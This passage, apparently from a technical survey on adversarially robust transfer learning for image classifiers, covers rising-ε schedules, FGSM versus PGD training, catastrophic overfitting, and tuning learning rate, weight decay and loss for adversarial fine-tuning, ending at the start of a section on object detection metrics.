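A sudden jump to full attack strength is worse than no schedule if it comes after the network has learned the task. With T₁ = T₂ = 12, validation accuracy collapses at the jump and never recovers. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the loss on attacked images as it lowers the clean loss, so by epoch 12 the loss under the full attack is very high. Increasing the strength gradually avoids the collapse, and the loss under attack then falls with little increase in the clean loss.

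Robust accuracy also depends on how long training runs at the full ε. When ε reaches its target only at the end of the run, clean accuracy is high but robust accuracy is lower. The study's standard schedule isn't the best one here. At 8/255, moving T₂ from 37 to 30 raises robust accuracy from 23.5% to 26.6% without changing clean accuracy. At 4/255, using T₁ = 5 and T₂ = 25 raises robust accuracy by 5.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

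These are test results for one network on one dataset, and some of the smaller differences could be noise. The paper gives two different clean accuracies, 13.2% and 6.5%, for Swin-B on Cars at a fixed 8/255. Still, a practitioner who cares mainly about robustness has good reason to try reaching the full ε after 50% or 60% of the epochs instead of 75%.

An automatic version chooses T₁ during training. It keeps ε at 0 until validation accuracy stops improving, with a tolerance of 2% and a patience of five epochs, then raises ε linearly until the end of the run. The researchers tested it with Swin-B and the supervised ConvNeXt on Aircraft, Caltech-256 and Cars. Clean accuracy was about the same as with the standard schedule or slightly higher, but robust accuracy was 2.2 to 7.4 points lower in all 12 comparisons, probably because this version spends no time at the full ε. Keeping the automatic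 start but finishing the increase earlier might recover some of the loss.

### Does the schedule replace robust pretraining?

On Aircraft, an ordinary Swin-B fine-tuned with the schedule has almost the same clean accuracy as a robust Swin-B fine-tuned at a fixed ε, but it is much less robust. The next table gives clean and robust accuracy on Aircraft at 4/255, in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary source, fixed ε | Ordinary source, rising ε | Robust source, fixed ε | Robust source, rising ε |
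|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 77.2 / 49.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 |
| ViT-B | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 | 63.5 / 34.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 | 66.5 / 36.2 |

For Swin-B and ConvNeXt, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust source models disappears, but the gap in robust accuracy is still about 24 points. For ViT-B and ResNet-50, both gaps remain.

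Robust source models don't need the schedule on this dataset. It raises their clean accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points but lowers their robust accuracy by 5.6 to 12.3 points. The drop in robust accuracy makes sense because the first 12 epochs are ordinary full fine-tuning, which tends to destroy the source model's robustness. The tradeoff is better on Caltech-256, where the robust ResNet-50 gains 4.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Expected robustness usually improves with a robust source model, but for ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 8/255, it falls from 62.2% to 57.1%.

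The advantage of robust pretraining has one exception. On Cars at 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt reaches 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy with a rising ε, while the robust ConvNeXt reaches 86.1% and 68.4% with a fixed ε. The same CLIP model scores 2.8% and 1.6% if ε is fixed from the start. An ordinary model pretrained on enough suitable data can therefore beat a robust one, but a practitioner who tested the CLIP model only at a fixed ε would have rejected it.

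### One attack step or several

Generating adversarial examples takes most of the computing time in adversarial fine-tuning. The cheapest option is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

PGD with seven steps needs seven forward and backward passes to build the attack, then one more to update the weights. FGSM needs two in total, so training with it should take about a quarter of the time.

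Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured almost exactly that saving. On one Nvidia A100, 40 epochs on Caltech-256 took 776 minutes with seven-step PGD and 192 with FGSM, averaged over four ways of adapting a Swin-B. Training fewer weights saves much less time, because the attack still has to pass through the whole network. With PGD, a linear probe took 719 minutes and full fine-tuning took 810.

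A rising ε also saves some time, since no attack is needed while ε is zero. By the same count of passes, the schedule with T₁ = 12 would take about a fifth less computation than 50 epochs of seven-step training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM has a bad reputation because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during training. FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image is a good guide to the loss at a distance of ε. Training can lower the loss by making this assumption false. The loss surface becomes curved, so that the single large step no longer causes an error but smaller steps still do. The training loss is then low even though the model has only become robust to FGSM.

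Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech-256 with FGSM at 8/255, and it ended with almost no robustness to PGD. Fine-tuning a robust Swin-B at the same ε did not cause this collapse. The networks differ in architecture as well as starting point, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

They then raised ε to find where FGSM fails. The table shows Swin-B's robust accuracy (%) on Caltech-256 under ten-step PGD, first for training with PGD and then for training with FGSM. Adapter trains small added layers, and BitFit trains only the bias terms.

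| Fine-tuning ε | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | BitFit | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.2 / 72.6 | 83.9 / 83.9 | 82.6 / 82.5 | 80.2 / 80.2 |
| 4/255 | 64.5 / 63.6 | 74.8 / 74.5 | 73.0 / 72.9 | 71.4 / 71.3 |
| 8/255 | 50.4 / 50.1 | 57.8 / 56.9 | 57.4 / 55.5 | 53.4 / 52.3 |
| 12/255 | 40.9 / 37.7 | 46.1 / 41.5 | 45.0 / 39.4 | – |
| 16/255 | 34.5 / 24.5 | 37.1 / 26.9 | 35.4 / 24.1 | 31.1 / 27.2 |
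| 24/255 | 2.9 / 9.1 | 25.7 / 5.9 | 23.7 / 9.1 | 17.8 / 11.9 |

Up to 8/255, the two attacks give similar results with every method. Collapse begins at 12/255 with full fine-tuning, 16/255 with Adapter and 24/255 with BitFit. The linear probe does not collapse even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights limits how far the features can change, and therefore how much the network can bend the loss surface. The order in which the methods collapse fits this explanation.

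The figures are from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, so they understate how much robustness is lost when a run collapses. At 12/255, full fine-tuning with FGSM looks only three points worse than with PGD, but the final FGSM model would be much less robust than the one from its best epoch.

Some of the gap between FGSM and PGD at large ε occurs without collapse, because FGSM is a weaker attack there and training on weaker examples produces less robustness. Zhao and Bagchi compared the two attacks on the same images and found that the perturbations pointed in increasingly different directions as ε grew. This explains why the linear probe at 32/255 reaches 5.0% robust accuracy with FGSM and 10.9% with PGD, although its training is stable.

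### Results by dataset

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when FGSM replaces seven-step PGD in training. Each entry gives the change in clean accuracy, then the change in robust accuracy, both averaged over the four adaptation methods.

| Dataset | Swin-B, 4/255 | Swin-B, 8/255 | ViT-B, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | +0.46 / −0.35 | +1.89 / −1.04 | +0.52 / −1.46 |
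| Stanford Dogs | +0.81 / +0.33 | +1.17 / −1.15 | +2.41 / −1.60 |
| Flowers | −0.22 / −0.40 | −0.06 / −1.10 | +0.29 / −1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.24 / −0.85 | +1.63 / −2.08 | +1.53 / −2.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.48 / −0.67 | +1.42 / −1.60 | +1.61 / −1.96 |

The drop in robust accuracy is small in every case, though it is largest on the CIFAR datasets and larger at 8/255 than at 4/255. Clean accuracy usually rises a little, as expected from training on weaker attacks.

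Swin-B models trained with FGSM and PGD also perform about equally well against AutoAttack. On 1,000 test images each from Stanford Dogs and Flowers, the average difference between them is 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is too small to matter. So the robustness of the FGSM-trained models isn't limited to PGD attacks.

Which weights to update can matter more than which attack to use. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, Adapter with FGSM reaches 56.9% robust accuracy in 198 minutes, while full fine-tuning with PGD reaches 50.2% in 810 minutes. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning with PGD has the higher robust accuracy, at 60.1% compared with 56.2%. A practitioner with limited computing time could therefore compare several adaptation methods using FGSM, then repeat only the best one with PGD.

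Two common remedies for catastrophic overfitting don't improve robust accuracy when fine-tuning on Caltech-256 at 8/255. One starts FGSM from a random point within the limit. The other, GradAlign, penalises the network when the gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. Plain FGSM averages 53.7% robust accuracy, the random start 53.3% and GradAlign 53.7%, and GradAlign takes 51% longer. In earlier work on training from scratch, the random start had raised robust accuracy by more than 7 points and GradAlign by more than 10.

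FGSM also shortens training for RoLI, the method from Hua and colleagues that needs two rounds of adversarial training. On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, using FGSM in both rounds gives 64.6% robust accuracy in 182 minutes, while using PGD in both takes 749 minutes to reach the same accuracy. But the adversarial linear probe alone reaches 69.0%, so on this dataset the second round made the model less robust with either attack.

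All of these fine-tuning runs start from networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. They are good evidence for using FGSM with a robust source model at a fine-tuning ε of up to 8/255. They don't show that FGSM is safe with an ordinary source model, whose loss surface hasn't been smoothed by adversarial training, and neither study combines FGSM with a rising ε. Accuracy under FGSM can stay high while real robustness collapses, so anyone who tries FGSM in either case should run a multi-step attack on a few hundred validation images after every epoch and keep the checkpoint that does best against it.

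## Tuning learning rate, weight decay and loss for each dataset

Weight decay alone can change the robust accuracy of a network trained from scratch by almost six points, which is more than most new training methods gain. There is less evidence on adversarial fine-tuning. The best learning rate varies between datasets, but in one direct comparison an automatic rule came within 1.3 points of tuning the learning rate for each dataset.

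### A best value that moves and a best value that matters

Two datasets can have different best values for a setting even though using one value for both does little harm. If A(h) is the accuracy on a new dataset with setting h, the cost of reusing an old value h₀ is

$$\max_h A(h) - A(h_0)$$

A list of the best hyperparameter values for each dataset doesn't show whether tuning is worthwhile unless it also includes the accuracy at other values. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.0001 for a dataset of cars and 0.00003 for one of birds. If the birds model reaches 35.0% robust accuracy at 0.00003 and 34.8% at 0.0001, reusing the rate from cars lowers robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, even though the best rates differ by about a factor of three.

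### Weight decay when training from scratch

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Four of the methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for two 34-layer wide ResNets, the second twice as wide as the first.

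| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean / robust | WRN-34-20, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 / 46.43 | 86.21 / 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 / 48.72 | 86.73 / 49.03 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 / 52.19 | 86.97 / 53.26 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improves both networks' robust accuracy by about 5.7 points but their clean accuracy by less than one point. Someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would therefore see almost no reason to prefer one value over the other.

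Overfitting seems to explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. With a small weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but its robust accuracy on new images peaks earlier and then falls. However, when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting set in, a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robust accuracy.

The size of the effect varies with the training method. With TRADES, going from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised robust accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points in six comparisons. With two faster methods, which train for 15 and 24 epochs, the same change added 1.1 and 1.4 points.

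The best weight decay also depends on the network. Pang and colleagues tried replacing ReLU, the function that each unit applies to its input, with seven alternatives. For four of them, they had to cut weight decay to 0.00005 because 0.0005 made the models much worse.

### Batch size and learning rate together

A larger batch means fewer weight updates per epoch. To compensate, a common rule is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues tested batch sizes with and without this rule, starting from a batch of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. The figures are clean accuracy and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, in per cent.

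| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate fixed at 0.1 | ResNet-18, rate scaled | WRN-34-10, rate fixed at 0.1 | WRN-34-10, rate scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80.08 / 51.31 | 82.44 / 52.48 | 84.20 / 54.69 | 85.40 / 54.86 |
| 128 | 82.52 / 53.58 | – | 86.07 / 56.60 | – |
| 256 | 83.33 / 52.20 | 82.24 / 52.52 | 86.21 / 52.90 | 85.89 / 56.09 |
| 512 | 83.40 / 50.69 | 82.16 / 53.36 | 86.29 / 50.17 | 86.47 / 55.49 |

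Training the WRN-34-10 with a batch size of 512 at the old learning rate lowers robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Scaling the learning rate with the batch size reduces the drop to 1.1 points, so most of the apparent effect of batch size comes from a poorly matched learning rate. Clean accuracy is again a bad guide, since at the fixed rate it rises slightly as robust accuracy falls.

Other settings mattered less. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less confident answers, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.8 points. Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training changed the result by less than half a point.

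Accuracy under attack differed between two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. ResNet-18 reached 48.5% under AutoAttack with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 42.4% with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. But Pang and colleagues report only one starting learning rate for AdamW, 0.0001, so the six-point gap may come from the learning rate. This result is weak evidence against using AdamW for fine-tuning, where it is common.

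All these results come from CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that they may not hold for other datasets.

### How the amount of data changes the best rate

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks on up to 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their hyperparameter search gave different settings for different amounts of data.

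| Training images | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 1,024 | 0.3 |
| More than 10 million, up to 200 million | 2,048 | 0.2 |
| 300 million | 2,048 | 0.1 |

The learning rate falls as the batch size rises, contrary to the scaling rule above. That rule assumes a fixed number of epochs on the same data. Here each network saw most images only once, so more data also meant longer training. Increasing the dataset from 10 million to 300 million images raised the number of weight updates from about 10,000 to 146,000. The lower rate may suit the longer training rather than the larger dataset, but these results can't separate the two effects.

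These results show that a learning rate found on one amount of data may not be the best for another, even when the images and the task stay the same. The main text doesn't give the accuracy lost by using the wrong rate. Fine-tuning datasets tend to have thousands of images, far below this range, so extrapolating from the table to choose a rate for them would be unwise.

### Two goals and two phases

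According to *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the settings that most affect robustness also tend to control how much clean accuracy is lost. The paper therefore treats tuning as a search with two objectives, robustness and clean accuracy. Such a search rarely has a single right answer. It produces a set of models that no other model beats on both measures, and the practitioner chooses among them according to the threat. The weight β in TRADES, for example, affects both measures, and how much it lowers clean accuracy depends on the dataset.

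*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) covers 19,208 configurations of nine hyperparameters. Its main finding is that the ordinary and adversarial phases of training need separate tuning. This matters for fine-tuning because practitioners often copy the learning rate and weight decay from a recipe for training on ordinary images.

The paper also proposes shortening the search by using trials with a faster form of adversarial training to predict which settings will work well with a slower one. Adding the choice of form to an existing search method made the search up to 2.1 times as fast, and up to 3.7 times as fast as HyperBand, a popular method that gives many settings a short trial and continues only with the best. In fine-tuning from a robust source model, most trials could use FGSM at an ε of up to 8/255, where Zhao and Bagchi found it nearly as good as PGD.

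### Why weight decay may matter less in fine-tuning

Weight decay has little time to act in a short run at a low learning rate. With SGD, if η is the learning rate, κ the weight decay and m the momentum (the share of the previous update that carries over into the next one), weight decay alone shrinks the weights at each update by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{\eta\,\kappa}{1-m}$$

Pang and colleagues' standard setting uses a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight decay of κ = 0.0005. Assuming the usual momentum of m = 0.9, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.05% per update, or about 18% per epoch. With κ = 0.0001, it would shrink them by about 4% per epoch.

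A typical fine-tuning run on the 5,994 training images of CUB-200 uses a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001, a batch size of 128 and 60 epochs. With the same momentum, weight decay would shrink the weights by less than 3% over the run. Multiplying κ by five would still have a much smaller effect than in training from scratch.

This is only an estimate, and a small change in the weights can still matter. But the estimate is a reason not to assume that Pang and colleagues' six-point effect carries over to fine-tuning. Because learning rate and weight decay act partly through their product, changing one can also change the best value of the other.

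### Best learning rates in ordinary fine-tuning

Li and colleagues published the learning rate they chose for each dataset and adaptation method when fine-tuning a vision transformer on ordinary images. The table gives the rates in units of 0.0001.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LoRA | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
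| Adapter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Compacter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (IA)³ | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The best learning rate varies between datasets by a factor of ten for LoRA and Adapter, and by a factor of about three for full fine-tuning. It depends at least as much on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for LoRA is 17 times the best for full fine-tuning, so a practitioner who changes the method should tune the learning rate again.

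The datasets that need a low learning rate differ from method to method. Adapter's lowest rate is on the birds of CUB-200, while LoRA's is on Stanford Dogs. If the best rate depended mostly on the dataset, it should be low on the same datasets for every method. Some of the differences may therefore come from choosing among several rates that work almost equally well. The accuracy at the other rates would show whether they do, but the appendix doesn't give it.

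The search range was also narrow. Li and colleagues tried four base rates, each multiplied by a factor for the method. Of the 25 best rates in the table, 15 are the highest tried for that method, so the true best values could be higher.

The table leaves out linear probing and BitFit because their printed learning rates look wrong. The appendix lists 0.000005 to 0.00001 for both, but the search it describes would give rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. Separate experiments on changes of image style use 0.0005 to 0.001 for the same two methods. A misprint seems likely, since BitFit reached about 90% clean accuracy on Caltech-256 within 1,000 steps, which would be surprising at such a low rate.

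### Does adversarial fine-tuning need careful tuning?

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, argued that adversarial fine-tuning is sensitive to its settings because it trains the backbone for two goals at once. (Xu is not the first author of *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, who has the same surname.) With a TRADES-style loss, one part of the gradient improves accuracy on clean images and the other reduces the effect of attacks. They measured the cosine similarity between the two parts, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when opposed. The similarity was low on DTD and other datasets. TWINS, Liu and colleagues' method with two versions of batch normalisation, had a higher similarity than plain fine-tuning and was slightly more robust.

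The argument has a weak point. If g_c is the gradient of the clean part and g_a that of the adversarial part, a small step of size η that reduces the clean part changes the adversarial part by about

$$-\eta\; g_c\cdot g_a$$

When the gradients are at right angles, their similarity is zero, so improving one part of the loss neither helps nor harms the other. The two parts conflict only when the similarity is negative. Comparing two methods that also differ in other ways can't show that low similarity causes lower robustness.

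Low similarity also doesn't measure sensitivity to the learning rate. As evidence of that sensitivity, Xu and colleagues mainly cite the grid search that Liu and colleagues ran for every dataset. The search shows that Liu and colleagues thought tuning was worth doing, but not how much tuning improved accuracy.

### Setting the learning rate and loss weights automatically

AutoLoRa separates the two jobs. It adds a small LoRA branch to the backbone, with less than 5% as many parameters, and sends clean images through the backbone and branch together. Attacked images go through the backbone alone. For a clean image x with label y and its attacked version x′, the loss is

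$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_B(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f_B(x)\big)$$

where f is the model without the branch and f_B is the model with it. The first term trains the branch but not the backbone. The last term pulls the predictions on attacked images towards the branch's predictions on clean ones, so the backbone still learns indirectly from clean images. After training, the branch is no longer needed.

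The two weights follow from s, the clean accuracy of f_B on the training images:

$$\lambda_1 = 1-s^{\alpha},\qquad \lambda_2 = 6\,s^{\alpha}$$

with α = 1 by default. When s is 0.25, λ₁ is 0.75 and λ₂ is 1.5, so training concentrates on clean images. When s reaches 0.9, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 5.4, so training concentrates on attacked images.

The learning rate starts at 0.01 and follows a rule borrowed from APGD's step size. Robust accuracy is checked at set epochs on 5% of the training images, held out for validation. The rate halves if accuracy has risen in too few of the recent epochs, or if the rate didn't change at the last check and the best accuracy hasn't improved since. After each halving, training restarts from the best checkpoint so far.

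The first condition appears to contain a misprint. As written, it halves the learning rate if robust accuracy fell in at most three quarters of the epochs, so it would halve the rate even in a run that improved at every epoch.

The best evidence for the rule comes from Xu and colleagues, who added it to TWINS with a ResNet-18. The table compares the rule with the learning rates that Liu and colleagues had tuned, showing percentage accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

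| Dataset | Validation images | Tuned rate | Automatic rate | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 85.27 / 53.04 | 85.43 / 52.98 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 63.03 / 30.37 | 63.66 / 30.33 | −0.04 |
| Caltech-256 | about 1,930 | 65.22 / 43.36 | 64.53 / 42.98 | −0.38 |
| DTD | 138 | 49.07 / 24.87 | 51.17 / 23.56 | −1.31 |

The automatic rate does as well as the tuned one on the two CIFAR datasets. It falls furthest short on DTD, where the rule used only 138 validation images. With robust accuracy near 25%, the standard error on so few images is almost four points, so noise could easily look like a stall. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, but a practitioner with a small dataset should set aside more than 5% for validation.

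The automatic rule still adapts to each dataset, so the test doesn't show that tuning is useless. Testing whether it is would take a third run with one fixed learning rate for all four datasets.

AutoLoRa, which combines automatic tuning with a new branch and loss, was more accurate than TWINS under AutoAttack on all six datasets with both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The average gain was 1.2 points with each network, and the largest was 3.0 points on Stanford Dogs. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points with ResNet-18 and 0.2 with ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times. These results don't measure the effect of automatic tuning alone.

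The method still uses fixed values for the starting learning rate, weight decay, batch size, α and the size of the branch, although the paper calls it "parameter-free". A branch of rank 8, the default, seems to suit every dataset. Of the four ranks tested, it gives the best robust accuracy on three datasets and is within 0.04 points of the best on CIFAR-100.

An α of 0.5 gives the highest robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, beating the default by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. Raising α to 3 lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

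### A search over 1,440 configurations

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* runs a separate hyperparameter search for every configuration. Earlier benchmarks of adversarial training from scratch used the same settings for all networks, which favours the networks that suit those settings.

Each search had 140 minutes on one graphics processor and used a scheduler based on HyperBand. The search covered five settings for full fine-tuning but only three for linear probing, because a frozen backbone needs no learning rate or weight decay.

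The scheduler compared trials by their validation loss, measured on a quarter of the validation images at a time. That is 63 images for 21 classes in Land-Use and 255 images for 102 classes in Flowers. Loss usually varies less than accuracy on so few images, but the choice between two similar settings must still have been partly luck.

The researchers released the best settings they found for each configuration and dataset. These are a sensible starting point for similar datasets, as long as the practitioner accounts for batch size. With 1,042 images per batch, 50 epochs gives only about 50 weight updates on Flowers and 350 on Cars. A learning rate chosen for so few updates may be too high for a run with batches of 128.

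### Choosing between TRADES and plain adversarial training

The same benchmark compares the two losses on all 40 backbones. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES has the higher sum score for 34 of them. Averaged over the 40 backbones, its mean accuracy across the benchmark's 30 combinations of test and dataset is about 8.5 percentage points higher than the other loss's. Some of this gain may come from higher accuracy on the clean and corrupted images.

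According to the paper, the advantage grows with network size. It is clear for convolutional networks and for those that mix convolution with attention, but networks that use only attention do about equally well with either loss.

Some accuracy gaps are implausibly large for two good training losses. CoaT Tiny, a small mixed network, averages 53% accuracy with TRADES and 20% with plain adversarial training. The plain run probably either lacked a working learning rate or started to learn too late.

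TRADES may avoid this problem because it includes an ordinary loss on clean images, which lets the network learn the classes from the first update. Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images, and *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* found that a full-strength attack can delay learning for many epochs. If TRADES does avoid this delay, part of its advantage is that it is easier to tune, which is still useful to someone who can't run many experiments. Raising ε gradually might give plain adversarial training some of this benefit.

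### Linear probing as a shortcut

Adversarially fine-tuning many source models for long enough to compare them takes a lot of computation. In the benchmark, 50 epochs of linear probing predicted the results of 50 epochs of full fine-tuning better than five epochs of full fine-tuning did. The prediction was most reliable with TRADES.

Linear probing doesn't reliably identify the best configuration for full fine-tuning. The best linear probe uses a robust DeiT-Small with plain adversarial training, but the same configuration ranks 39th of 80 by sum score after full fine-tuning. The overall winner, the ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-22k, isn't among the top eleven linear probes by Borda score. Probing also favours robust source models, so it makes sense to rank robust and ordinary ones separately and fully fine-tune the best few of each.

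A single adversarial probe takes almost as long as full fine-tuning, so probing saves time mainly by having fewer settings to search. The backbone's learning rate isn't one of those settings, so probing can't help to choose it.

### Effect sizes compared

The next table collects the main effects, in percentage points. A comparison counts as controlled if only the named setting changed.

| Change | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy | Controlled? |
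|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: weight decay 0.0001 to 0.0005 | +0.2 to +0.8 | +5.7 to +5.8 | Yes |
| From scratch with TRADES: weight decay 0.0002 to 0.0005 | −0.5 to +1.4 | +2.0 to +3.8 | Yes |
| From scratch: batch size 128 to 512, same learning rate | +0.2 to +0.9 | −2.9 to −6.4 | Yes |
| From scratch: batch size 128 to 512, learning rate scaled | −0.4 to +0.4 | −0.2 to −1.1 | Both settings changed |
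| From scratch: SGD to AdamW | −0.8 | −6.1 | No, the learning rate also changed |
| Fine-tuning: tuned to automatic learning rate in TWINS | −0.7 to +2.1 | 0.0 to −1.3 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning: tuned TWINS to AutoLoRa | −1.3 to +0.7 | +0.3 to +3.0 | No, the loss and network also changed |

All the large effects found in controlled comparisons come from training from scratch on CIFAR-10. The only controlled comparison for fine-tuning is between two reasonable ways of setting the learning rate, so it doesn't measure how much a bad rate would reduce performance. The failed runs in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggest that the reduction can be very large.

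### Comparing methods fairly

The reported gains from new fine-tuning methods are often smaller than the effects of ordinary hyperparameters. AutoLoRa gained 1.2 points over TWINS, which gained 1.2 points over plain adversarial fine-tuning. A difference of that size could easily arise if one method had better hyperparameters than the other.

When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of the original 0.0002, it beat the models that had led the AutoAttack benchmark. Some methods published in the meantime had looked better than TRADES partly because its original weight decay was too low.

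Reusing another study's settings can cause the same problem. For its comparison with plain fine-tuning, the AutoLoRa study took the learning rates and loss weights from Liu and colleagues, whose main experiments used robust source models. With a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning and TWINS reached almost the same robust accuracy under PGD (30.1% and 30.4%). With an ordinary ResNet-18, plain fine-tuning reached 13.3% and TWINS 26.2%. TWINS may work better with an ordinary source model, but the borrowed settings may also have been poor for plain fine-tuning. A separate hyperparameter search for the ordinary model would show which explanation is right.

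*A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives every search equal computing time, which reflects the limits practitioners work under. An equal number of trials is better for supporting a claim that one architecture or source model is inherently more robust. In either case, researchers should report the number of trials and the range of each setting, so readers can see whether the best configuration lies at the edge of a range.

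AutoLoRa and the methods it is compared with all use the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test images. Selecting on test images makes every result slightly too high, though it probably affects the comparison between methods less.

PGD can also miss differences that AutoAttack detects. With a ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs, AutoLoRa leads TWINS by only 0.3 points under PGD but by 3.0 under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues found that stopping the training attack early for some images lowered robust accuracy by less than one point under PGD but by about two to two and a half under AutoAttack. A search that relied on PGD might accept this change because it adds four points of clean accuracy.

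### A tuning procedure

For adversarial fine-tuning on a new dataset, the following order keeps the search manageable.

1. Fix the norm, the fine-tuning ε, the batch size and the data augmentation. Set aside validation images. At 30% robust accuracy, the standard error is about three points with 250 validation images and 1.5 with 1,000. If the dataset is too small to spare that many, average over several different splits.
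2. If there are many candidate source models, rank them with adversarial linear probes. Keep the best two or three robust models and the best two or three ordinary ones.
3. Search the learning rates first, with separate values for the backbone and the final layer. Try values about three times apart over a range of at least a hundredfold, and extend the range if the best value is at either end. Don't stop a trial before the network has had time to start learning.
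4. Try two or three values of weight decay at the best learning rate, in full-length runs. Short trials are misleading here because a small weight decay learns faster at first, even when a larger one gives the better final model.
5. Compare TRADES with plain adversarial training, and try several values of β. Give each loss the same number of learning-rate trials.
6. Record clean and robust accuracy for every run, and decide in advance how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Multi-step PGD is good enough for most of the search, but test the finalists with AutoAttack on validation images.
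7. Repeat the best two or three settings with at least three random seeds, and use validation accuracy to choose the checkpoint from each run. Run the test set once, at the end.

If only a few runs are possible, the learning rate is the best hyperparameter to tune. Weight decay probably has little effect in a short run, and batch size matters mainly because it affects which learning rate works best. With a robust source model, the automatic rule from AutoLoRa is a reasonable substitute for a search, provided the validation set is large enough to detect a real improvement.

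## Object detection, segmentation and zero-shot recognition

Robust backbones can also improve object detection and segmentation on unaltered images, but they help more clearly when training on the new task is also adversarial. In zero-shot recognition, where a model handles new classes without further training, one round of adversarial tuning can make the model more resistant to attack across many tasks, though it loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

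### How detectors and segmenters reuse a backbone

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it with a class. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, and instance segmentation also outlines each object separately. For all three tasks, practitioners usually take the backbone from an ImageNet classifier, add modules with random weights, and train the whole network on the new task.

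Scoring a detector starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If two 10 × 10 pixel boxes are offset by two pixels horizontally, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. That prediction counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

Average precision (AP) then combines two measures. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. Suppose an image contains two cars and the detector returns three boxes. In order of confidence, the first is correct, the second wrong and the third correct. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half, and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so

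$$\mathrm{AP} = 0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.83$$

The final score averages AP over the classes. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The standard score for COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The older PASCAL VOC dataset has 20 classes. For semantic segmentation, the usual score is mean IoU (mIoU), which computes the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each class over the whole test set, then averages over the classes.

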